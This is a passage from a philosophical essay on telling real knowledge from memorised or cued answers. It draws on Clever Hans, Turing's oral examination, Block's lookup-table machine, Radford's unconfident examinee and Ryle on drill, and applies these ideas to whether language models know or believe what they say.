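| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

In one series, von Osten himself was the questioner. Hans tapped fourteen for an eight and seventeen for a ten when von Osten did not know the card, but tapped both numbers correctly when he did. Over all the tests, Hans was right 90 to 100 per cent of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10 per cent of the time when the questioner did not. Pfungst attributed the correct answers in the second case to chance, and concluded that the horse could not read, count or calculate.

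The experimenters had trouble keeping everyone present ignorant of the answers. When they asked the horse Hans what day of the week various dates fell on, he got four out of fourteen right. His keeper was standing by and knew the days for those four. When they asked about more distant dates, neither Hans nor the keeper could give the day.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people asked only silently. Pfungst found that the horse did just as well when he did not ask the question even silently. He then fitted Hans with large blinders. In 35 tests in which the horse certainly could not see the questioner, he gave two right answers. When the questioner was in view, 89 per cent of the answers were right even with the blinders on, so discomfort does not explain the failures. Hans never seemed to look at the cards or the objects he was supposed to be counting, but he made great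 efforts to see the questioner.

By watching von Osten, Pfungst discovered that Hans was responding to the questioner's movements. After asking a question, the questioner bent his head and body slightly forward without meaning to, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped.

As long as the questioner knew the answers, Hans satisfied both of Russell's conditions. He gave different answers to different questions and the same answer to the same question, and the answers were correct. But he was responding, very accurately, to the questioner's posture. Asking him more varied questions would never have revealed this, because the questioner's head movements varied along with the questions. To find it out, the experimenters had to change what the questioner knew while keeping the kind of question the same.

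Children can use such cues too. A pupil who is asked for six times nine, starts to say "fifty-" and sees the teacher's face brighten at the beginning of "four" can answer correctly while knowing very little about the multiplication. A written test removes these cues, and so does using a questioner who has not seen the answers.

### Turing's oral examination

An examiner cannot follow up an answer in a written exam. The British mathematician Alan Turing stressed the value of follow-up questions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game, now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Typed messages rule out the kind of cue that Hans relied on, although the judge's wording may still hint at the answer.

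Turing considered an objection from the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that nobody could agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that if you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, the same is true of a person. He doubted that Jefferson would accept that conclusion. He also pointed out that examiners already use the imitation game, without the human competitor, when they hold an oral examination to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

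To illustrate, Turing invented part of an oral examination on a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests that "a winter's day" would scan, and the candidate says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The candidate then agrees that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's novel, is in a way a reminder of Christmas, and the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

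Knowing the sonnet by heart would not have supplied any of these answers. The candidate needs to know something about metre, what people find flattering, and how an ordinary example differs from an exceptional one. The examiner also makes up each question in response to the previous answer, so the candidate could hardly have rehearsed the whole sequence. A good oral examiner adapts the questions in this way to distinguish knowledge from memorisation.

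Turing did not think Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep giving answers like these. He took the phrase to cover devices such as a recording of a sonnet played from time to time. His dialogue does not show that any machine could keep giving such answers.

The method also depends on the examiner's skill. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block describes a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark that contained "my". This was enough to fool people in short conversations, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately. But people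 who set out to explore what it could do were rarely fooled for long.

In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) describes this contrast using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, "friendly conversation" and "aggressive probing". He observes that people usually test language models by the oral method too. A friendly conversation contains few questions that can distinguish knowledge from a language habit. The judge accepts each answer that sounds right and moves on, like a teacher who asks only for products from the multiplication table.

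### Block's machine

Block argued that, at least in principle, a skilled judge who can ask anything might never expose a candidate that has no understanding. He was attacking the view that intelligence, by which he meant having thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view already allows for unlimited variation in the questions, since it covers everything the judge might have said as well as what the judge did say.

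Block's counterexample uses a lookup table, a stored list that pairs each possible question with its answer. In this case the "question" is the whole conversation so far. The machine works as follows:

1. The designers fix the length of the test at, say, one hour. A typist can produce only a finite number of different texts in an hour, although the number is enormous.
2. A very large team of programmers picks out all the texts that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
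3. They record all these conversations on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that start with A, picks one of them at random, and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types another sentence, C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

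In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott gives an example in which the judge remarks on the sunshine and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. When the judge admits to having lied about the weather, the machine guesses that it has passed the first part of the test. The machine has only matched one string of letters against others, though its reply sounds quick-witted. McDermott adds that the lookup table would have to store delays as well as answers. Aunt Bertha, whom the machine imitates, would presumably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge would notice if the machine didn't.

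Block also described a more compact version, structured as a tree. The programmers write one sensible reply to each thing the judge might say first, then one reply to each thing the judge might say after that, and so on. This avoids storing the same opening many times, but it doesn't make the machine more intelligent.

The machine is built to handle every discriminating question that fits into the hour, without guessing or watching the judge's head for cues. Yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the machine or person produces it. He did not require that process to be human. He would call Martians intelligent if they traded, argued and made films as people do, even if their minds worked on quite different principles. His example shows only that at least one way of producing sensible answers is not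 intelligent.

He offered a more familiar case in support. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, and people think he is a genius. He plays second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves against the other. When people learn this, they stop thinking he is a genius, although none of the moves has changed.

### Whether the intelligence belongs to the makers

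Block said that all the intelligence the lookup-table machine exhibits is that of its programmers. One could object that the same is true of any machine people design. He answered that designers might one day equip a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. But if the lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that pun for that point in the conversation.

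This distinction is useful for examiners because it resembles the one between a pupil who works out an answer and a pupil who repeats what the teacher said. But Block's final reason for calling the machine unintelligent is that its information processing is so elementary. In a note, he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident, with no programmers. He admits that he cannot say much about what richer processing would involve.

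McDermott objects that if people write the table, they have not built a candidate at all, because the judge is really talking to them after a delay. He starts with an actor who types Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, which is plainly cheating. He then imagines a crowd of actors who prepare a reply to every possible next remark, staying one step ahead of the judge, then two, then three, until they have recorded every reply before the test begins. He sees no point along the way at which the cheating stops.

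McDermott then describes a way to make the table without any actors. He imagines a program that accurately models the mind of a person like Aunt Bertha. Software engineers have automatic methods for rewriting programs without changing what they do, such as replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. McDermott argues that, for a conversation of limited length, a long series of such changes would turn the model of Aunt Bertha into Block's table. He asks at which change the model, if it was intelligent, stopped being so, and he finds no plausible answer. He concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

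This second argument is weaker than it looks. Small changes can add up to a real difference even if no single one matters, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The rewriting would also require working out in advance what the model would say to every possible remark, and it is hard to see how to do this without in effect running the model on all of them. The finished table would then relay the model's thinking, much as the other table relays the actors'. So the two arguments conflict, and the objection to the actors' table seems to apply to both tables.

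An examiner can draw much the same conclusion whichever of them is right. Barring an extreme coincidence, an hour of sensible replies is good evidence that some intelligence produced them at some time, but not conclusive evidence that the intelligence belongs to the candidate giving them.

### Whether the size of the table matters

The most natural reaction to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, and his own estimate supports this. There are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposed, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

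McDermott estimated the size of the tree version more carefully. He limited the judge to 85 words at a time, mostly from a list of the 10,000 most common, and still got about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about 10¹⁸⁵ in the smallest units physicists use, so the entries for the judge's first remark alone would not fit in it. The number of entries for fifty exchanges has more than 17,000 digits.

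Block replied that this does not matter to his argument. He was criticising a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute such a claim, even if it is physically impossible to build. He added, less convincingly, that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes could fit into a space the size of a head.

But a test can be reliable without defining what it tests for. According to McDermott, the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing never meant to define thinking, only to say that a machine that did well in the game would in fact be thinking. A machine that cannot exist is not a counterexample to that claim, because the claim is only about machines that could exist.

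McDermott mentions David Dowe and Alan Hájek, who would add the condition that a program be reasonably small, so that it has to compress what it contains about the world. Block had already discussed a similar proposal, that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in the resources required. He welcomed it as a concession, because anyone who adds such a condition accepts that a machine's internal workings matter as well as its answers. He seems to be right. The concession doesn't create a problem for an examiner, however, since she can use what she knows about a candidate's memory without having a theory of intelligence.

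A related objection is that the programmers have to know how long the test will last. If a judge kept talking for a minute past the hour, a machine programmed for a one-hour test would have no replies left. Block answered that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test lasting five hundred years. This is a fair reply to someone defining intelligence, but in practice an examiner who can extend the test without warning has an advantage over a candidate who has memorised a script.

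A complete table would be too large to build, but a partial one could be built. Block suggested that a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's might do as well as most people, since people get bored and stop listening. McDermott replied that no short list of tricks would greatly reduce the number of conversations to be stored, and that a program with enough good techniques to succeed would no longer be trivial. Whether a small table is enough depends on how demanding the judge is, since a few stored remarks may be enough for a chat about the weather but not for the examination on the sonnet.

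### When an examiner can rule out memory

A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries, which a child can memorise. There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a table for every pair has 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries. That is too many for nearly all children to memorise, though perhaps not for a child with an exceptional memory.

There are 90,000 five-digit numbers, from 10,000 to 99,999, so a table of all their products has 90,000 × 90,000 entries, or 8.1 billion. Someone who read one entry every second without a break would take about 257 years to finish. If a pupil correctly multiplies two five-digit numbers picked at random, an examiner can safely conclude that the pupil has not memorised the table. She cannot conclude this about a computer, because each product fits into five bytes and the whole table, at about 40 gigabytes, would fit on an ordinary memory card.

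With twenty-digit numbers, the table is too big for a computer as well. There are 9 × 10¹⁹ such numbers, which make about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs. Even if a one-gram memory card could hold a trillion entries, the cards for the full table would weigh about as much as the Earth. Storing each pair only once, regardless of order, would only halve the weight.

A machine could still store part of the table. If it stored 10¹⁵ of the products, the chance that it had stored the product of a randomly chosen pair of twenty-digit numbers would be about 1 in 8 × 10²⁴. One correct answer therefore rules out a stored answer for all practical purposes, provided that the examiner chose the numbers at random and nobody gave the machine the result.

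A large range of possible questions helps only if the examiner uses it, and examiners often do not choose at random. People asked to think of a long number tend to favour certain patterns, and examination boards set questions that look like last year's. A candidate who has memorised the answers to a few hundred old questions may do very well on a paper that could in theory have contained billions of others. Fixed tests of language models have the same weakness.

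Asking someone to multiply two random twenty-digit numbers rules out a memorised answer, but not the use of memory. The method taught in school takes 400 products of single digits, all from a memorised table of 100 entries, and then a lot of addition. Someone who does this correctly has a general method, but a pupil can learn that method by drill and carry it out perfectly without being able to explain why each row of working starts one place further to the left.

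Russell's example of perfect accuracy was a calculating machine that could instantly multiply 34,521 by 19,987. The machines of his day calculated the answer, 689,971,227, with gears rather than looking it up in a table of 8.1 billion entries. Russell still refused to say that the machine knew the answer, because it had no purpose of its own in giving it.

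## Whether knowing an answer requires a purpose, a belief or a reason

Russell would not credit the calculating machine with knowledge, because it had no purpose of its own. Most later philosophers have required a belief and a good reason for holding it. Any of these conditions might exclude the machine, but each could also exclude pupils whom we normally credit with knowing their multiplication tables.

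### The machine, the pigeon and the liar

Russell observed that the machine does not want to impress anyone and takes no pride in its work. He called the missing quality appropriateness, meaning how well a response serves the responder's own purpose. Accuracy and appropriateness can conflict. A man chased by a tiger would learn more about it by turning round to look, but running would suit his purpose better. Purpose also explains why people say that a carrier pigeon knows the way home. If it flew to some place at random, nobody would say that it had known the way there, just as nobody says that a stone rolling downhill knows the way to the valley.

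To show that accuracy needs this addition, Russell imagined two people, one of whom believes whatever the other disbelieves. If one is always right and the other always wrong, they are still equally accurate in Russell's sense. Similarly, a thermometer that fell in warm weather and rose in cold would be just as sensitive as an ordinary one. Russell said the practical difference is that the person who always believed falsely would soon come to a bad end.

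An observer who can see only behaviour must work out what the answers mean before checking whether they are true, so requiring true answers is less simple than it may seem. Suppose a pupil says "no" to every correct sum and "yes" to every incorrect one. If she also hands over the wrong money in shops, she probably has false beliefs about arithmetic. If she always hands over the right money, she has more likely learned "yes" and "no" the wrong way round. Whether she gets what she wants helps the observer decide which explanation is right.

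Purpose also matters when someone lies. Russell pointed out that if a speaker means to deceive, the falsehood of the answers shows knowledge. For example, a girl who wants to stay in the lower set with her friend might get all twenty sums wrong on her teacher's test, where each sum has two possible answers. Someone who was guessing would get about ten right, and would have less than one chance in a million of missing all twenty. The girl must therefore know most of the answers, even though she would score zero.

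### Idle answers and trained goals

The condition seems too strong for people who answer without caring. A man washing the dishes may murmur the answers to a radio quiz with nothing to gain. Russell allowed for this by requiring only that the general type of response be appropriate, not each instance. Answering questions correctly generally serves the man's purposes, even if it doesn't on this occasion.

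A man so depressed that he wants nothing is a harder case for the view that knowing requires a purpose, because he still knows his own address. One could say that the address would serve him if he came to want to go home. But this weakens the condition so much that the calculating machine meets it too, since the right product would serve its purposes if it had any.

Much therefore depends on what it takes to have a purpose. In an earlier lecture of the same book, Russell defined purpose by behaviour. If an animal keeps moving until a certain result comes about and then rests, that result is its purpose. The calculating machine has no purpose in this sense, since it turns its gears and stops whether or not they were set correctly. But a language model asked to repair a faulty program may change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again until the program works. This fits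 Russell's definition rather well, except that the model is not an animal.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that a model could acquire such aims through training. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer is for making juice because someone designed it for that. A language model has no ancestors, and its designers cannot foresee the final settings of its network. But training resembles selection because it keeps settings that score well and changes those that score badly. Cappelen and Dever see no good reason to accept that evolution can create aims but deny that training can. They also argue that ChatGPT aims at the truth because the people who wrote its training text mostly intended to write what was true.

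This last step is doubtful. In the first stage of training, a network scores well by predicting what people wrote, so repeating a common mistake scores better than correcting it. A survey by Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describes a more promising version of the argument, which relies on the later stage in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters favour factual accuracy, this stage can select internal states because they contribute to accurate answers, although the raters can reward only what they believe is accurate.

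Something can also have a function without having a purpose of its own, as a heart pumps blood without wanting to. Cappelen and Dever discuss an objection from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who hold that language models have no interests, so nothing can be good or bad for them. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that models cannot make assertions, because asserting something requires being open to penalties for getting it wrong, and a penalty has to be bad for whoever receives it.

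Russell's remarks about pride and cleverness suggest that he had something like interests in mind, but his definition of purpose requires much less. Under that definition, his condition excludes the calculating machine but probably not a system that keeps working at a task until it succeeds. If the condition requires something like interests, it may exclude both, but then an examiner would have to find out whether the candidate cares about anything before deciding whether it knows what six nines are. That seems to be the wrong order. Caring explains why being right about the tiger matters to the man, but it is much less clear that caring is part of knowing where the tiger is.

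### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

According to a standard analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. In 1966 the philosopher Colin Radford challenged the belief requirement with an example about a student called Jean, who is quite sure that he knows no English history. When asked for dates, such as the year Queen Elizabeth I died, Jean feels that he is guessing, but many of his answers are right. He is surprised and concludes that he knew some history after all. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it.

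Jean is very unlikely to be guessing, even if he feels that he is. If he picked each year at random from a range of fifty, he would get three given dates right only once in 125,000 attempts. He must have learned the dates at some time, and he is drawing on what he learned to answer. Radford later said that Jean knows the dates because he remembers them.

*Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) sets out several ways philosophers defended the requirement of belief. Keith Lehrer and others replied that since Jean does not believe the date, he does not know it. This keeps the analysis intact, but implies that examiners often credit nervous candidates with knowledge they do not have. L. Jonathan Cohen replied that Jean does believe it, and that he seems not to because we look at his behaviour over too short a time. David Armstrong suggested that Jean might hold two conflicting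 beliefs, but thought the case too unclear to test a theory. He said philosophers should build their theory on more secure examples and then see what it implies about Jean. Radford answered in 1988 that perhaps the case was clear, and that other philosophers had relied on too narrow a range of examples.

### What people say about the examinee

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, tested whether people without philosophical training share Radford's view. They offered passers-by at the University of Wisconsin–Madison chocolate bars to answer a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and said either whether the character knew something or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

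In their adaptation of Radford's example, Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited the date of Elizabeth's death to a friend a few hours earlier. Just as she reaches that question, the teacher announces that one minute is left. Kate panics, cannot recall the date, decides she has to guess, and writes "1603", which is right.

| Story | Said the character knew | Said the character believed |
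|---|---|---|
| Kate "guesses" the date she has learned | 87% | 37% |
| A driver has read that a bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly drives towards it | 67% | 50% |
| A professor has good evidence that athletes do as well as her other students, but treats them as less able | 63% | 23% |
| After a horror film about creatures in taps, a viewer shouts when her friend turns one on | 83% | 30% |
| A husband dismisses plain evidence of his wife's affair | 87% | 67% |

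Across all five stories, 77 per cent of people said that the character knew and 41 per cent said that the character believed. The differences for the driver and the husband were not statistically significant on their own. In another version, Kate wrote the wrong year, "1613", and 27 per cent said that she believed it. So the low figure for belief is probably not due to people avoiding the word "believe" when "know" would also be true.

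One result is awkward for Radford's side. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth died in 1603, 77 per cent said yes, nearly as many as said that she knew it. They suggest that people took "thought" to mean something like "guessed" or "suspected". That may be right, but the result also shows that people's answers depend heavily on which ordinary word for belief the question contains.

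To explain the pattern, they borrow Ryle's idea that "know" describes a capacity to get something right, while "believe" describes a tendency to act and think in a certain way. Someone may know how to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. Kate similarly has the capacity to give the date, but for one bad minute she lacks the usual tendency to rely on it.

Rose and Schaffer confirmed the basic result before they criticised it. They put both questions about Kate to the same 35 people. Eighteen said that she knew but did not believe, a combination that most philosophers had thought impossible. Ten said that she did both, four that she believed without knowing, and three that she did neither.

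They explain this by distinguishing two senses of "believe". It can mean consciously endorsing a thought, which Kate fails to do, or having information available in the mind, which they think she does. They compare her to a fragile glass packed for posting. The glass does not break when someone drops the parcel, but it is still fragile, because the packing only hides its fragility. They think Kate's panic likewise hides a belief she has had all along.

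Rose and Schaffer support this with arithmetic. Suppose that everyone who says Kate knows the date would also say that she believes it in the sense of stored information, but that half of them read the question about belief in the other sense. Then half of the 87 per cent who said she knows, or about 43 per cent of the group, would say she believes it. The observed figure was 37 per cent, a difference of two people in a group of thirty. They then reworded the questions to bring out the sense of stored information, and report that this reversed the original result.

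They make a good case that Kate has the date stored in her mind, but their defence makes the belief requirement much less interesting. If believing something only means having the information available, a child who has learned the nine times table by rote believes that six nines are fifty-four, and a computer with the table in its memory nearly meets the same condition. If belief requires conscious endorsement, Kate does not meet the requirement, and neither does anyone who is asleep. Schwitzgebel (2013) thought that even the critical follow-up studies raised problems for the belief requirement, though he did not expect philosophers to agree about this for long.

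A condition between these two would require a person to rely on the information fairly consistently. A girl who says "fifty-four" in class but offers £45 for six £9 tickets would then be a borderline case. Millière and Buckner report a similar argument about language models, that they cannot have stable beliefs if their answers vary with the wording of the question. Researchers have also looked for beliefs in the networks' internal states.

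### Lucky, reliable and justified answers

Three children may all say that six nines are fifty-four. Anna remembers only that it is fifty-four or fifty-six, and picks the right one by luck. Ben has learned the table by heart and would say "fifty-four" whenever he was asked, so his answer is reliable. Clara can also justify her answer by giving a reason, for instance that six tens are sixty and six nines are six less.

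Almost everyone would deny that Anna knows the answer, but Ben is harder to judge. He is right because his teacher drilled him from a correct table, not by accident. If the teacher had miscopied the answer, Ben would give the wrong number just as confidently and could not detect the mistake himself. His reliability depends on the people who made and checked the table. Philosophers who think that knowledge needs only a reliable source would say that he knows. Those who think that it requires a reason would want more from him, although he could fairly say that his teacher is usually right.

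But a reason does not always rule out luck. In *Human Knowledge*, Russell described a man who looks at a clock, unaware that it has stopped, just when it happens to show the right time. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, since clocks are usually right, but he does not know the time. Clara could be in a similar position if she had worked out the sum through two mistakes that cancelled out. An examiner who wants to exclude luck has to consider whether the candidate can give a reason and how that reason is connected with the truth.

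Cappelen and Dever ask what reason a language model could have for answering that the capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar. They reject the simple reply that its training text stated this, because the network could not yet understand English when it encountered the text. They suggest instead that the model has evidence in its own disposition to continue a sentence in a certain way. Similarly, a fluent speaker can feel that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say why, and Cappelen and Dever think this feeling is good evidence about grammar.

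But the comparison is not close. A speaker's trained feeling for English grammar is a good guide because what counts as grammatical depends on how English speakers talk. The capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on how people tend to finish sentences, so the model's disposition is a good guide to it only if the people who wrote the text were mostly right and the training preserved what they got right. In that case the model is in much the same position as Ben, whose answers are reliable because of what other people did.

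### The examiner and the inquirer

Whether Ben's answer is good enough depends partly on who is asking. The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Deciding to Believe* (1970), complained that philosophers had concentrated on what he called the examiner's situation. An examiner already has the answer, hears someone else give it, and asks whether that person knows it or merely believes it. The answer itself is of no use to the examiner, who therefore considers only the other person's credentials. This makes it natural to suppose that knowledge is belief plus something impressive, such as good reasons.

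Williams thought this situation was unusual. More often, people ask who knows something because they need to find it out themselves. Someone who wants to catch a train wants a reliable source of information about trains, and cares little whether the source can justify the information. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel count Williams among the philosophers who deny that knowledge requires belief.

Edward Craig developed a similar idea in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990). He asked why people would need a concept of knowledge, instead of looking for a definition that fits every example. People need true beliefs about their surroundings, and others are often better placed to get those beliefs. A man up a tree, for example, can see a tiger that someone on the ground cannot. According to Craig, the word "know" began as a way of marking good informants. A good informant is within reach, willing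 to tell, likely enough to be right for the inquirer's purposes, and recognisable as likely to be right.

Craig distinguished informants, who can understand what an inquirer wants to know and help, from mere sources of information, such as a felled tree whose rings reveal its age. Russell's person who always believes falsely would be a useful source on questions with only two possible answers, but only for people who knew about the defect and could take the opposite of each answer. For people who didn't know, such a person would be a terrible informant. Even those who knew would learn little by asking what six nines are, because the answer would rule out only one number.

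A reliable habit can give an inquirer the right answer and still leave most of an examiner's questions unanswered. Someone buying six £9 tickets can rely on Ben for the price, whether he works it out or recites it. His teacher doesn't need the number. She may want to know whether he is ready for long division or would notice a misprint in the times table, and she can learn little about either from his recitation.

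In Kate's case, by contrast, an examiner who sees "1603" on her paper gives her the mark, but an inquirer who asked her for the date at that moment would hear that she was only guessing and would sensibly ask someone else. If knowing meant being a good informant for this inquirer, Kate would not know. Craig thought the concept of knowledge had moved away from any one inquirer's needs, because people store information for later use and recommend informants to one another. On his view, someone could know something even if nobody can currently tell that she does.

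An inquirer, unlike an examiner, also cannot check the answer against one she already has, so she needs some sign of when to trust the source. A child who doesn't know usually hesitates, but a language model may state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. Cappelen and Dever quote the philosopher Emma Borg's objection that models go on to support their false claims with made-up evidence. If a model is right 95 times in 100 and its mistakes look like its correct answers, it may be a good enough informant about where to eat but a bad one about the dose of a medicine.

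### Whether answering a question shows belief and intention

Someone who calls a language model a good informant need not say that it has beliefs or intentions. Cappelen and Dever say both. They start from what they regard as a simple observation, that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then add several links between one mental feature and another:

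1. If something reliably gives correct answers on a subject, it knows things about that subject.
2. If it knows those things, it also believes them.
3. If it answers questions, it performs actions.
4. If it performs actions, it has intentions, and therefore goals.

In "Going Whole Hog", Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They treat correct answers as strong evidence of knowledge, not as what knowledge consists of. Block's imagined machine, which answers everything from a lookup table, therefore does not refute them. It shows that this evidence could be misleading, just as someone found standing over a corpse with a knife might be innocent, though most people would still suspect him.

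They defend the first link by arguing that examinations would otherwise be pointless, since teachers give tests because correct answers are a sign of what pupils know. They then imagine someone who accepts that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, has correctly named the capital of Spain, but denies that it knows the capital. They object that Claude's success would then look like an unexplained fluke, and that nobody would have any reason to rely on it again. But they overlook reliable habits. The calculating machine's gears explain why its products are correct, and people rely on such machines without first deciding whether the machines know anything.

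Radford's example counts somewhat against the second link, but only weakly if the link is just a matter of evidence, because most people who know a date also believe it.

The main difficulty is that "answer" has two senses. In a thin sense, anything that produces the right response to a question answers it, including a calculator. In a fuller sense, answering means saying something with the intention of telling the questioner. ChatGPT clearly answers questions in the thin sense, but that doesn't show that it has intentions. Answering in the fuller sense would show this, but critics dispute that ChatGPT does so.

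One of Cappelen and Dever's several replies is that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without. They put the success rate well above 99 per cent, since hardly anyone thinks that a refrigerator has a mind or that a neighbour is a machine. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, fooled some people, but not for long. They argue that if millions of users who have talked to language models at length judge that the models understand them, that is strong evidence that the models do.

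But people achieved this success rate with neighbours and refrigerators, which are easy to tell apart, not with machines that had learned from an enormous amount of human conversation. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge in a note that people might be detecting other people and inferring minds from that. If so, people's success would be little evidence that they can detect minds in anything else. Cappelen and Dever doubt this explanation, because readers attribute minds to fictional creatures even when the creatures have very strange bodies. But fiction writers usually make it plain that such creatures think.

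Another reply is that people mean their statements about language models literally. Someone who complains that the refrigerator is angry will take it back if challenged and explain that the ice machine keeps turning off. Someone who says that ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it and describe the directions, which suggests that she is not speaking loosely. But a driver who says that the satnav told him to turn left would also stand by that, without supposing that it intended to tell him anything. The test seems to show that the thin sense of "tell", which requires no intention, is literal, and the critics can accept that.

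Russell's machine is a problem for the whole argument. It reliably gives correct answers to any number of multiplication sums. If this counts as answering in the relevant sense, the links imply that the machine believes the products and intends to state them, which few people would accept. If it does not count because the machine has no intentions, one must establish that ChatGPT has intentions before saying that it answers. Cappelen and Dever could reply that flexibility is what matters, since they say that ELIZA could do only a few things and that language models can respond sensibly to almost anything. That is a better argument, but it relies on the range of things the models can do rather than on the plain observation that they answer questions.

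Cappelen and Dever also point out that an argument of this form can run in either direction. If the murderer must have owned a gun and Smith seems not to own one, Smith may be innocent. But if the other evidence against Smith is strong enough, it shows that he has a gun somewhere. Similarly, if answering requires intentions, a critic may conclude that ChatGPT does not answer, while Cappelen and Dever may conclude that it has intentions. The better conclusion depends on which side has the stronger evidence, and the critics would need a positive reason to deny that a model has intentions, beyond a feeling that machines are not the sort of thing that has them.

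Deliberately wrong answers could provide some evidence about intention. Williams thought that full belief requires being able to say something other than what one believes. The girl who wanted to stay in the lower set could do this, since she used what she knew to avoid every right answer. An examiner could ask any candidate to do the same with a list of sums, each with two answers to choose from. A habit of saying "fifty-four" after "six nines" would not be enough, because the candidate has to identify the right answer and then choose the other one. A language model that succeeded would have shown that it can use the same information both to give right answers and to avoid them. This would not settle whether it also had a purpose of its own, because it would have given wrong answers only when asked.

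## The difference between reciting an answer and understanding it

A girl who can avoid every right answer on purpose can do more with the multiplication table than recite it. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosophers Gilbert Ryle, Ludwig Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars explained understanding in terms of what people can do rather than a private event that accompanies their words. This brought them close to behaviourism, but they all denied that everything people learn to do is a habit.

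### Ryle on drill and training

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) imagined two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by rote while thinking about cricket and the other while thinking what he is doing. An onlooker might see and hear no difference. Ryle rejected the idea that the second boy's answer is intelligent because of something else he is doing in private, and mocked this idea as "the ghost in the machine". He pointed out that the hidden activity would itself have to be intelligent, which would need explaining as much as the answer did. He also thought that if understanding were hidden in this way, nobody could tell whether anyone else understood anything. Yet, as he observed, teachers and examiners already know well enough how to judge people's intellects and correct their own mistakes about them.

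According to Ryle, people tell skill from luck by considering what else a person can do. A soldier who hits the bull's eye may be lucky or skilful. If he is skilful, he will probably come close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can advise the man next to him about the wind. A drunkard at a chessboard may make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan, but the spectators attribute it to luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he cannot say what threat he was facing.

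Ryle thought that people acquire habits by drill, which dispenses with intelligence, and intelligent capacities by training, which develops it. Recruits learn to slope arms, and children learn the alphabet and the multiplication tables, by repeating them until they can do them in their sleep. Each performance of a mere habit is a copy of the one before. Training includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement. A soldier needs this kind of teaching to read a map, because a person performing intelligently adapts to the circumstances and learns from what went wrong last time.

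A habit produces much the same behavior each time, as when a smoker lights his pipe, but people can show what they know or believe in many different ways. Ryle described a skater who keeps insisting that the ice will hold, but stays at the edge of the pond and calls his children away from the middle. The skater's words are poor evidence of what he believes because his other actions conflict with them.

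Suppose a teacher writes out the nine times table with one mistake: 9, 18, 27, 36, 45, 56, 63. A girl who can only chant the table may still notice that 56 sounds wrong, so catching the mistake is weak evidence of understanding. A girl who has learned to calculate can also explain that the step from 45 to 56 is eleven instead of nine, and that the number should be 54. The teacher would learn more by using a table that neither girl has memorized, such as 17, 34, 51, 69, 85. The second girl can add 17 to 51 and find that the fourth number should be 68, but the first has no memorized table to check against.

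Ryle gave a similar example of using a lesson. A man who tells himself that there are seven two-gallon tins of petrol in the garage can then tell himself that there are fourteen gallons. His arithmetic teacher probably never mentioned petrol. Ryle thought that learning a lesson means becoming able to do various things, most of which do not repeat its words.

### Whether the line between drill and training is sharp

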